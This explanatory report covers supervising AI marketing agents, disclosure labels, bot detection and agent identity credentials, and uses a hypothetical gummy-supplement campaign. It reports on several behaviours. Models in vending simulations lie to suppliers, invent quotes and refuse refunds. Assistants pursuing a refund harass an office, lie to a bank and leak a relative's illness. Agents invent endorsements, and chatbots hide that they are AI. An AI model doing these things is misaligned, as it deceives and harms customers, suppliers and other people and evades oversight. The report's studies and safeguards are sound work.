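Andon Labs tests much larger commercial models without modifying them. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored only on its final bank balance. BusinessDay reports that Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, made $8,017 and sold a customer an expired item.

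Newer models have not become steadily more honest. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, but the model earned much less than earlier Claude models and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. A month later, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 also invented quotes and refunded customers only $8.54 across six competitive runs.

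Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. In another run, a new supplier matched a false quote, so the lie improved the score. Yet GPT-6 Astra never lied and earned the most, an average of $15,515. An honest model can therefore be profitable, but a seller cannot assume that the latest model will be both, so it has to test the version it plans to use and test again after every upgrade.

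Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the statement up. Section 5 also covers honest mistakes, so a count of lies understates a seller's legal exposure. But most of these lies were about wholesale prices, so they are only indirect evidence about advertising.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated advertising on a social network, where 16 to 64 agents promoted products and earned a reward for each vote from simulated users. The agents' instructions included rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies. The agents ran on Qwen3-Next-80B, and part of the work was repeated with GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers made half the agents bad, either by training them on harmful advice and insecure code or by prompting them to win at all costs.

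The bad agents invented product claims and user endorsements, and filed false reports against competitors. When a single report was enough to remove an agent, agents trained on the harmful material got honest agents removed almost as fast as dishonest ones. The experiment does not show how often an ordinary agent would do this. But the training material had nothing to do with marketing, so a seller that customises a model with its own data, on any subject, should check the model's advertising afterwards. It should also prevent the agent from reporting other people's posts.

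### Eight steps for running a campaign

Since instructions alone are unreliable, most of these steps use software or people to enforce them.

| Step | Main alternative | What the alternative costs | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a goal that does not reward deception | Count sales alone | False claims improve the score | Complaints rise along with sales |
| 2. Limit accounts and personas | Let the agent open accounts | Nobody has a full list of what it published | A post appears from an unlisted account |
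| 3. Keep a file of approved claims | Let the agent find its own selling points | The seller may have no evidence for them | A post contains a fact that is not in the file |
| 4. Attach disclosures in the publishing software | Ask for them in the prompt | Some posts go out without one | A live post shows no disclosure on a phone |
| 5. Require human approval for defined categories | Approve every post | Staff time, and reviewers who stop reading | Reviewers approve long posts within seconds |
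| 6. Sample the rest | Wait for complaints | Errors spread until somebody objects | Outsiders find problems that the samples missed |
| 7. Log instructions and actions | Keep only sales figures | Nobody can trace an error to its cause | A live post has no matching record |
| 8. Correct and report errors | Quietly delete the post | Buyers stay misled and the cause remains | The same claim returns |

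### Setting the goal

The gummy seller's goal should count only sales to buyers who did not ask for their money back within 30 days. It should count refund requests rather than refunds paid, and a person should decide the requests. Otherwise the agent could improve its score by refusing refunds, as Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did in the vending simulation. The drawback is that the seller has to wait a month for each result.

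The instructions should also specify when the agent should give up. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a test by the company Vals AI in which six personal assistant models pursued a refund after the 28-day claim deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 contacted a politician's office 50 times, Gemini lied to a bank, and one assistant revealed a family member's illness to five companies to gain leverage.

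The instruction for the gummies could be: "Sell jars through the brand's own accounts, using only claims in the approved file. Never invent a customer, a study or a result. If you cannot reach the target this way, stop and report that."

The sales target should be realistic. In a real-money test that ended in December 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. The figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales across all 15 businesses, and every business lost money. Astra's businesses lost the least on average and sold nothing. The test lasted only about three days, and no business ran without the rules for comparison, so it does not show how the rules affected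 sales. It does suggest that 1,000 sales in a month would be an ambitious target for an agent that follows them.

### Controlling accounts and claims

The safest way to limit which accounts an agent can post from is to not give it the passwords. The agent sends each draft to a separate publishing program, which holds the passwords and posts only to accounts on a list. The agent's browser should be able to read pages but not submit forms, because otherwise the agent could sign up under a new persona. The drawback is that a person has to add each new account to the list.

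The same program can limit the number of messages and posts. A maximum of two unanswered messages per recipient would have stopped the agent from contacting the politician's office a third time. A daily limit on posts gives staff time to notice a mistake before the agent repeats it many times.

FTC staff advise advertisers to give influencers a list of the health claims they may make and tell them not to go beyond it. An agent needs a more detailed version. For each claim, the file should record:

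- the approved wording
- the evidence, and who checked it
- the product version and countries it applies to
- the date when someone must check it again

A seller could let its marketing agent say "Each gummy contains 3 mg of melatonin" if it had a laboratory certificate, but it would need a suitable study to allow "Asleep in twenty minutes." To use a customer's quotation, the seller needs a record of who said it and that they agreed to its use.

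The publishing program can hold back any draft that contains a number, health term or customer story that does not match the file. A list of banned words would be easier to build, but it would not have caught the silicone watch case, because "silicone" is an ordinary word. Requiring the exact approved wording is safest but makes the advertising repetitive. If the agent may paraphrase, someone has to check that "supports sleep" has not turned into "cures insomnia".

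Only people should be able to edit the file, because an agent that can approve its own claims could repeat the AI Village agents' mistake. Those agents copied an error from one another and presented a charity's refusal as an endorsement.

### Attaching disclosures and requiring approval

Even an agent told to include a disclosure in every post may leave it out. If it did so once in every 100 posts, six of the 600 gummy comments would lack one. The publishing program should add the disclosure after the agent finishes writing, and block the post if the disclosure doesn't fit. It should then open the live post at phone size and check that the disclosure is visible without a click. Setting this up takes programming work for each platform, and a change in a site's layout can break it.

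Because the program cannot edit posts by the five human influencers, the agent should send them the exact disclosure wording and withhold payment until someone has seen the live post.

Approving everything in advance is the most cautious option, and FTC staff recommend considering it for influencers because reviewing drafts is much easier than finding posts later. The staff see no practical way to monitor Instagram Stories and other short-lived posts in real time, so they advise requiring prior approval for those. A person spending 30 seconds on each comment could read 600 in five hours, which is a modest amount of work for a company selling a health product.

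A larger campaign can reserve approval for the posts most likely to cause harm. For the gummies, these would include:

- health claims that depart from the approved wording
- replies to anyone who mentions an illness, a medicine, pregnancy or a child
- testimonials and comparisons with named competitors
- agreements with influencers
- the first posts in a new outlet, country or language

The reviewer needs to see the conversation as well as the draft, because a reply like "yes, that's fine" can't be judged without the question it answers, which might be about epilepsy medicine. To check whether reviewers are still reading the drafts, the company can add a few deliberately false ones to the queue and count how many are approved. These drafts must go to a test version of the system that cannot publish.

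### How many posts to check

FTC staff describe four parts of a reasonable programme for people who promote a product online. The advertiser explains which claims these promoters may make, tells them how to disclose their connection, periodically searches for what they are saying and acts on anything questionable. Staff don't set a percentage of posts to check. If regular monitoring is too much work, staff suggest approving posts in advance instead. A company that hires a public relations firm to run the programme should ask for regular reports and still check for itself.

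This advice does not mention AI agents, but a company could hardly justify checking its own software less carefully than it checks influencers. If fifty influencers each post once a week, one person spending 30 seconds on each post can read a week's posts in 25 minutes. At the same speed, reading 50,000 posts from an agent would take about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks.

A reviewer who reads only a small random sample of an agent's posts can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose 1% of the agent's 50,000 posts, or 500 posts, break the law. Each randomly chosen post has a 99% chance of being acceptable, so the chance that all 100 posts in a sample are acceptable is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The reviewer therefore has about a 63% chance of catching at least one violation.

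| Posts in the sample | Reading time at 30 seconds each | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 minutes | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 2.5 hours | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 8.3 hours | Over 99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 25 hours | Over 99% | 95% |

Finding no violations in a sample of 100 posts is only weak evidence that the rest comply. If 3% of 50,000 posts were violations, or 1,500 posts, a sample of 100 would still contain none about once in 20 tries. Sampling also leaves most violations online. If there were 500, catching one would leave the other 499 up until somebody looked for them.

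These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every violation. If the reviewer misses one in five, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 posts falls from 63% to 55%. An AI checker can read all 50,000 posts, but it makes mistakes too. Ye and Steinhardt found that their automated judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81–89% of agents. Where they differed, the cheaper judge was more likely to miss a violation than to raise a false alarm. A company should test its checker on posts with known violations before relying on it.

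A false line in an agent's notes can appear in thousands of posts, whereas one influencer's mistake usually stays in that person's own posts. This makes an agent more dangerous but easier to correct, since a text search for the false line will find most of the copies. A sensible check therefore combines an automated search of every post with a random sample of at least 300. Staff should draw a new sample each week, because an agent can start well and get worse, as some of the AI Village's Claude agents did after their first five or ten emails. They should also search the web for the brand's name, since the company's own records cannot include posts from accounts it does not know about.

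If these measures are too expensive, the seller can publish fewer posts. FTC staff accept that no advertiser can know about every statement its influencers make. But a seller should not count on the same tolerance for its own software, because Ferguson believes companies cannot blame their agents.

### Keeping records and correcting errors

The log should hold the goal, every version of the instructions and the claims file, the model version, the pages and messages the agent read, each draft, each published post and the name of anyone who approved it. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Since the FTC can have three years to sue over a rule violation, the company should keep the log at least that long. Storage is cheap, but the records may contain strangers' personal details, which the company then has to protect. The records can also be evidence of what the company knew, so someone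 has to read the warnings in them.

An agent's actions deserve more attention than its explanations. Ye and Steinhardt point out that an agent can act strategically without stating a plan in its reasoning, so searching the reasoning for words such as "pretend" or "fake" will not find every problem.

When a company finds a false claim, it should first pause the agent and save a copy of the post. It can then search for the same claim elsewhere, correct or remove every instance, and use the log to find the cause. Under the Endorsement Guides (eCFR), an advertiser should fix the problem and prevent it from happening again. If the gummy agent had copied "asleep in twenty minutes" from a competitor's page into its notes, deleting the posts would leave the claim in the notes, and the agent could use it again.

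Reporting the error means telling the people who can limit the harm: the manager in charge, any influencer who repeated the claim, the forum, and buyers who may have relied on it. Section 5 does not require a company to report itself to the FTC. Offering refunds costs money and draws attention to the mistake, but it reduces customers' losses and gives the company evidence that it acted in good faith.

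Repeated errors should lead to tighter limits. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, the most consistent system, which ranked first or second in 11 of 12 set-ups, lowered an agent's reliability score each time it filed a false report about another agent. With a starting score of two-thirds and a penalty factor of three, one false report cut the score to one-third and a second cut it to one-sixth. A seller with several marketing agents could adapt this by checking more of an agent's posts after its first false claim, requiring approval for every post after the second, and shutting the agent down after the third.

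## Labels that tell the public a speaker is a machine

Supervision protects people only when sellers do it carefully. To protect people from other sellers' agents, several of the laws described earlier require whoever runs an agent to disclose that it is a machine. The label helps only if sellers attach it, people notice it, understand it and act differently because of it, and someone can catch the sellers who leave it off.

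### How often sellers and platforms attach labels

Influencers are a useful comparison because they have had to label paid posts for years. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) collected 50,000 pieces of content from Instagram and TikTok, and 43% of the advertising it found fell short of the disclosure rules, according to the law firm Stephens Scown. About 80% of the failing posts had no disclosure at all. Enforcement seems to help a little. Lewis Silkin's *ASA publishes new report on influencer transparency* (2025) notes that accounts the ASA had monitored in 2021 increased the share of advertisements they labelled adequately from 35% to 49% in 2024.

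Travel influencers did much worse. The ASA's *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report* (2026) identified 276 travel advertisements, of which 20% had an adequate label, 11% an inadequate one and 69% none. The ASA chose this sector because of its poor record, so it is not typical. But reviewers could count only the advertising they recognised, so both studies miss the best-hidden posts.

AI labels often come from the platform rather than the seller. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded output from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard hidden marks showing that AI had made them, yet the platforms labelled only 61%. The researchers also had experts look for deepfakes among public posts on subjects that pose a risk to society under EU law. The deepfakes they found had a median of 160,000 views, and the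 platforms had labelled a third of them.

A journalist ran a similar test with more than 200 images and videos for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The test should have been easy, because all the files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and every platform had promised to label AI content.

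Accounts that mass-produce AI content are closer to marketing agents. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that such accounts posted over 80% of the synthetic imagery in TikTok search results. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which their creators had applied TikTok's label to 30% of posts and disclosed the AI in the caption of another 12%, while TikTok itself had labelled 1%.

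In June 2026, Meta began scanning every advertisement on Facebook and Instagram for AI-made images and video, and advertisers cannot opt out of the label, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. However, Meta says the label may appear inside the advertisement's menu, where few people are likely to look. The scanning and labels do not affect the 600 gummy comments, which are unpaid text with no image file to scan.

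### Whether a chatbot discloses what it is

An AI agent can also disclose that it is a machine by answering honestly when someone asks, "Are you a bot?" *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, put that question to 17 text models in wordings from real people. Each model played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and its instructions did not mention disclosure. Depending on the model, between 8% and 92% of answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI. The researchers then told the six best text and speech models never to say they were AI, and the rates fell to between 3% and 27%.

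In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona. They asked each model whether it was an AI, using five versions of the question 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was an AI.

Giving a model a persona can make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI, even if nobody asks it to hide this. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) about their knowledge and expertise. Without a persona, 99.8% of answers acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. When the models played professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, 36.2% of answers did, and some answers described years of medical training.

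Diep also tested adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon persona's instructions, which raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty barely changed the rate. Sellers should include the specific sentence, but a third of the answers still lacked a disclosure with it, so a fixed notice from the publishing software is more reliable.

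These tests provide only indirect evidence about California's bot law, which applies to the person using the bot, not to the model. It is unclear how many sellers comply with the law. The tests show that a seller can usually hide an agent's identity with one sentence of instructions.

Utah's law generally requires disclosure only when a consumer clearly asks, which is a weakness because people often don't ask directly, even when they want to know. *RealityTest* told participants to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and they asked directly in only 31% of their replies. In others, they asked personal questions, such as whether the speaker was married, or set a task. Shoppers with no reason to be suspicious would presumably ask even less often.

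### What people notice and understand

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a prominent label in two experiments with 2,012 people. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books.

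Afterwards the researchers asked participants which books the chatbot had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of their answers that were correct, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% when the chatbot promoted books without a label, and 35.1% when participants were warned beforehand and saw "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. The researchers suggest that many people saw the label but did not connect it with the chatbot's advice.

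"Sponsored" is a commercial disclosure with a fairly clear meaning. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, consumers in research for the ASA found "Ad", "Paid Partnership" and "Commission Paid" the clearest labels, especially when they appeared at the start of a post.

"AI-generated" is more ambiguous, because it could mean that software wrote every word without supervision or that it tidied up a photograph. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi, which found that people distrusted AI-labelled headlines because they assumed AI had done all the work. Readers of a gummy advertisement could make the same mistake about a picture that a person had designed and checked. They could also take the label as a judgment of the product, although it gives no information about whether the gummies work.

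People react to these labels quickly. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while people looked at faces, some of which were mislabeled. The label affected how people processed a face before they had fully evaluated it, so a wrong label can do harm even if a platform corrects it later.

### Effects on sales and persuasion

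An older field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), found the largest drop in sales from disclosing that a seller is a machine. Xueming Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%, which would put the chatbot slightly behind an inexperienced worker.

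Luo said that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt because they thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic (*Artificial intelligence can improve sales by four times*, 2019). The calls in the study followed a rigid structure, and people have since grown used to much better chatbots, so disclosure may reduce sales less today.

Recent studies disagree on whether disclosing the use of AI makes advertisements less effective. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments in which images made entirely by AI attracted up to 19% more clicks than images by human experts, but telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. In a test by the research company MediaScience, 900 Americans saw video advertisements with one of four AI labels or none. EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports that none of the labels significantly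 reduced brand choice, memory or liking. An earlier study, *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, found a benefit from disclosing ChatGPT's role.

The content of the message may explain some of the disagreement. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues randomly assigned 152,634 users of an Asian car-sales site to see different summaries of customer reviews. When a summary covered both strengths and weaknesses, labelling it "AI-Generated" raised the share of product views that led to a dealer appointment from 2.5% to 3.0%, but purchases fell from 70 to 38. The researchers think buyers worried more about the cars' weaknesses because they trusted the AI to have read all the reviews.

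The AI label reduced sales when the summary was balanced but not when it contained only praise. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were so few purchases, but the pattern is awkward for regulators.

Labels do less to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. The message moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the effect did not differ significantly between those told that an AI wrote it, those told that a human expert did, and those told nothing. Salvi and colleagues found that 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted one without a label, compared with 22.4% of those using ordinary search. Adding a warning and a label lowered the chatbot figure to 55.5%, which was not a statistically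 significant drop.

One possible explanation is that a label mainly affects whether people listen to a machine at all. A customer can hang up on a bot and a web user can ignore an advertisement, but participants in the persuasion experiments had agreed to read the message or talk to the chatbot. The car buyers don't fit this explanation, since the label made them more interested at first and less willing to buy later. Still, the explanation suggests that a labelled gummy persona would lose many readers but remain almost as convincing to those who kept reading.

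### The reason to hide

Suppose an unlabelled sales agent would sell 1,000 jars of gummies at $30 each, and a label would cut sales by 79.7%, as in Luo's phone calls. Labelling would cost the seller about $23,900 in revenue. Utah's maximum fine for one violation is $2,500, so a single fine would be cheaper than complying even if the state caught every offender. If the fine were $250,000, labelling would be cheaper only if the seller expected to get caught at least one time in ten.

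Sellers whose ads contain no false claims also have an incentive to hide their use of AI. *AI Disguise*, a study of more than 16 billion ad views, found that AI-made images attracted more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they did not look like AI.

The evidence so far suggests that labels could still reduce trust even if requiring everyone to use them made them ordinary. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

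### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich concealed their use of AI for much the same reason. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers said disclosure would have made the study "unfeasible", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

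Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked:

- One model selected posts that it could answer without recent news.
- For some posts, another model guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- The system wrote 16 replies, and a model chose the best in a knockout contest.
- An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes, once a researcher had checked it for harmful content.

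The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Personalised replies received a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with 3% for ordinary users' comments. These rates exclude more than half of the 1,061 posts the accounts had answered, because those posts had disappeared by the end, so the real advantage could be larger or smaller.

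Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft says users never raised concerns about AI. Some users may have suspected it privately, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them.

Reddit's software did better than its users at catching the accounts. Its spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 from other people, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company did not know about the experiment while it was running (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so the filters seem to have caught individual accounts without revealing that they were connected.

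Reddit later banned all the accounts, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The experiment used almost as many accounts as the gummy campaign but involved far more human checking. A seller that skipped the checking might leave more clues, such as repeated phrases or 20 comments in one minute.

### Detection errors

People are also poor at recognising AI voices. *RealityTest* cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time.

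To identify a machine speaker, software can look for hidden marks in a file, patterns in the writing or suspicious account activity. The marks are the most direct evidence, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms commonly strip them from uploaded files. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors from six of 13 AI companies and fooled all but one.

Writing patterns are weaker evidence. OpenAI withdrew its text detector in 2023 because of its low accuracy. In the company's tests, it recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. Detectors have improved since then, but AI writing has too.

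Even a good detector produces many false alarms if most accounts are human. Suppose 500 of a forum's 10,000 accounts, or 5%, are automated. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 human accounts, it adds another 475. Slightly more than half of the 925 flagged accounts are therefore human.

The table applies the same calculation to other cases. Its last row treats each account as a single piece of text.

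| Forum and detector | Automated accounts caught | People wrongly flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 accounts, 5% automated, 5% false alarms | 450 of 500 | 475 | 51% |
| The same forum, 1% false alarms | 450 of 500 | 95 | 17% |
| Sleep forum with 3,000 accounts, including 40 gummy personas, 5% false alarms | 36 of 40 | 148 | 80% |
| The first forum, with the error rates of OpenAI's 2023 detector | 130 of 500 | 855 | 87% |

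Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few bots. Even if the first forum's detector caught every automated account, 49% of the accounts it flagged would still be human.

A platform that labels or bans every flagged account will punish many innocent people. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that platforms have wrongly flagged work by creators who pride themselves on not using AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let creators appeal when their human work is mislabelled as AI.

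A flag is more useful as a reason to investigate than as proof that an account is automated. A moderator can check whether several flagged accounts share an internet address, joined in the same week or recommend the same product. Requiring a second test to agree with the first greatly reduces false alarms, provided that the two tests do not make the same mistakes. In the 10,000-account forum, two such tests with the same error rates would agree in flagging about 405 automated accounts and 24 people.

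### Who bears the cost of a labelling duty

Honest sellers lose sales by attaching the label, and dishonest sellers who ignore it usually aren't caught. The IAB, an advertising industry body, accepts the lost sales where AI could mislead consumers. But according to MediaPost's *IAB AI labeling cuts clickthroughs by a third*, the IAB argues that labelling harmless uses "penalizes advertisers without protecting consumers" and may make people tired of labels.

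Labels can also make unlabelled posts more credible. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. If readers of the sleep forum got used to labels on honest agents, they might take a missing label to mean that the gummy personas were real people.

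Supporters of a labelling duty can reply that it makes concealed bots easier to prosecute. Under a strict duty, a regulator would need to prove only that the account was automated and had no label. Section 5 requires proof that hiding the software was likely to affect people's decisions. California's law loses much of this advantage because it requires proof of intent, while Maine's keeps more of it. A strict duty matters most for agents that say nothing false, such as the sleep adviser "Dana". It adds little against the 40 invented customers, whose testimonials are already illegal.

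Enforcement would be easy where the seller is known. In a day, an investigator could open the chat windows of fifty online shops, record which assistants disclose that they are AI without being asked, and then ask each one whether it is human. Enforcement would be far harder in a forum, where the investigator must first find the automated accounts among thousands of human ones.

The case for requiring a visible label is strongest when the duty is limited to software that talks to customers individually and could pass for a person. Customers can ask such an agent follow-up questions and may rely on its answers, and regulators can easily test it. The case is weaker for a picture of a sleeping woman in an openly branded advertisement, because few buyers would decide differently if they knew AI had made the picture.

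Even if it works perfectly, the label "I am an AI" does not identify the seller, so a reader who lost $30 on the gummies would not know whom to complain about.

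## Credentials that trace an agent to its owner

Suppose "Marie", one of the 40 gummy personas, tells a forum member that she works nights and that the gummies put her to sleep in twenty minutes. Even if her comment is labelled as AI, the software behind it might belong to the gummy company, a stranger earning commission or a rival trying to get the company into trouble.

When a human agent makes a contract and hides whom they represent, the other side can usually hold the agent personally liable, but when a software agent's owner is hidden, there is nobody to pursue. Riedl and Desai call this the "disclosure problem". People need to know who is behind an agent to decide whether to do business with it, and computer scientists have mostly ignored that need.

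A credential is verifiable data that ties an agent to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare it to a car's licence plate. Anyone can read the number, but the owner's name is in a register. An agent's owner could likewise stay anonymous until someone with a legal reason asked for the name.

### What investigators lack today

An investigator can find the gummy seller fairly easily by buying a jar and following the payment, because card processors check the identity of the businesses they serve. Proving that the seller's software wrote Marie's comment is harder. The investigator has to ask the forum for the account's email and internet address, ask a network or hosting company who was using that internet address, and compare the answers for all 40 accounts. Some of these requests need a court order, and a VPN can make the internet address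 useless.

A credential would therefore mostly save time. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposes such credentials, acknowledges that if an agent made scam calls, the police might find the culprit through internet addresses anyway. A credential could also help clear a brand when somebody else's agent had promoted its products.

### Identifiers for running agents

The 2024 paper proposes a kind of serial number for each "instance", meaning one running copy of an AI system with its own user and history. The company that hosts the system issues the number and can attach a description of the system, a record of past incidents and the numbers of any agents the instance started.

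The links between agents would be especially useful in the gummy case. If the main agent started a sub-agent for each persona, all 40 would have different numbers but the same parent. If a moderator reported Marie, the host could find the other 39 through that parent.

A forum that receives a number has to make sure that no one altered it on the way, forged it in the host's name, or attached a genuine number to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration, and a digital signature from the host prevents forgery. To keep a number from being attached to a different agent, the host has to tie it to the agent's output. Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods for this from C2PA, a standard for recording where a piece of media came from. They would let services limit what an agent without a number can do, but not shut it out.

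An agent's serial number does not by itself identify the owner. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add "identity binding", which means verifying the owner's identity and linking it to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it under set conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

### Permission signed by the owner

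South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, start from the technology behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. Their system uses three linked digital tokens:

- one from an identity provider, which establishes who the user is
- one for the agent, which describes the software
- one that the user signs, which states what this agent may do for them and for how long

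A website checks the signatures and the limits before it lets the agent act, and can refuse an agent that has no valid permission.

A token that records what the owner allowed would be better evidence than a serial number. If the gummy company had authorised its agent to post only from the brand's account, Marie's comment would have had no valid permission. If an employee had approved 40 forum accounts, the tokens would make that hard to deny. But a token can only limit actions that a computer can recognise, such as which site the agent uses or how much it spends, so it can't easily restrict an agent to posting true comments.

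### Signed web requests

Browsers already send websites a line of text, the user-agent string, that is meant to identify them but is unreliable. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, points out that Chrome's string also contains the names of Mozilla and Safari, because sites used to withhold features from browsers they did not recognise. The browsers Vivaldi and Brave often send Chrome's string for the same reason.

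*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents send extra lines stating their identity, the human they represent and their purpose. These lines would not be reliable on their own, since a dishonest operator can write anything in them.

Web Bot Auth adds a signature. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on it in 2025. It works like this:

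1. The agent's operator creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key on its own website.
2. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address of the public one.
3. The site that receives the request fetches the public key and checks that the signature fits.

A valid signature proves that the request came from whoever controls that website. If the website belongs to a large AI company, the forum learns which company runs the agent but not which customer sent it. If the gummy seller signs with a key on a website it registered last week, the forum learns only the website's address. An unsigned request looks like any other visit, and the forum has to decide whether to accept it.

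### Payment networks

Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes for shopping agents in 2025. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests similar to those in Web Bot Auth, so a shop can check that Visa has approved the agent and that a real customer sent it. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens to use in place of a card number. A shop can turn away an agent that is not in the scheme or treat its order as a higher fraud risk.

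These schemes protect shops from dishonest buyers, so they do little about dishonest sellers and wouldn't cover Marie, who never buys anything. The networks could extend their checks to agents that buy advertising, but that would miss the gummy agent, which chose forum comments because they were free.

### Registered bots and verified humans

Some platforms ask operators to register their bots. X lets the owner of an automated account link it to the account of the person who manages it, and its developer policy requires bots that use its programming interface to state who is responsible for them. An agent that works through the ordinary website, as the AI Village agents did with Gmail, doesn't use that interface, so if it isn't registered, the platform has to detect it another way.

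The opposite approach is to make humans prove they are human. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed "personhood credentials". A government or other trusted body would issue one to each person, and websites could check it without learning the person's name. A forum could allow each person a single account. A gummy company with three staff would get three personas instead of 40, unless it paid other people to use their credentials. At a hypothetical $10 each, the other 37 would cost $370 of its $500 budget.

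A personhood credential doesn't show who wrote a comment, because an employee can pass the check and then hand the account to an AI agent.

| Design | What the forum learns about Marie's comment | What an investigator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the running agent | Which host's agent posted it, and that it shares a parent with other personas | The customer's name, from the host |
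| Signed permission | Whether a verified user allowed the agent to post there | Whether that user worked for the gummy seller |
| Signed web request | Which website vouches for the agent | Who owns the website, or which of its customers sent the agent |
| Payment-network scheme | Nothing | Everything, though a test purchase identifies the seller |
| Bot registration | Which account manages "Marie" | The person behind the managing account |
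| Personhood credential | That some human once passed a check | Who that was, and whether software wrote the comment |

### How many agents identify themselves

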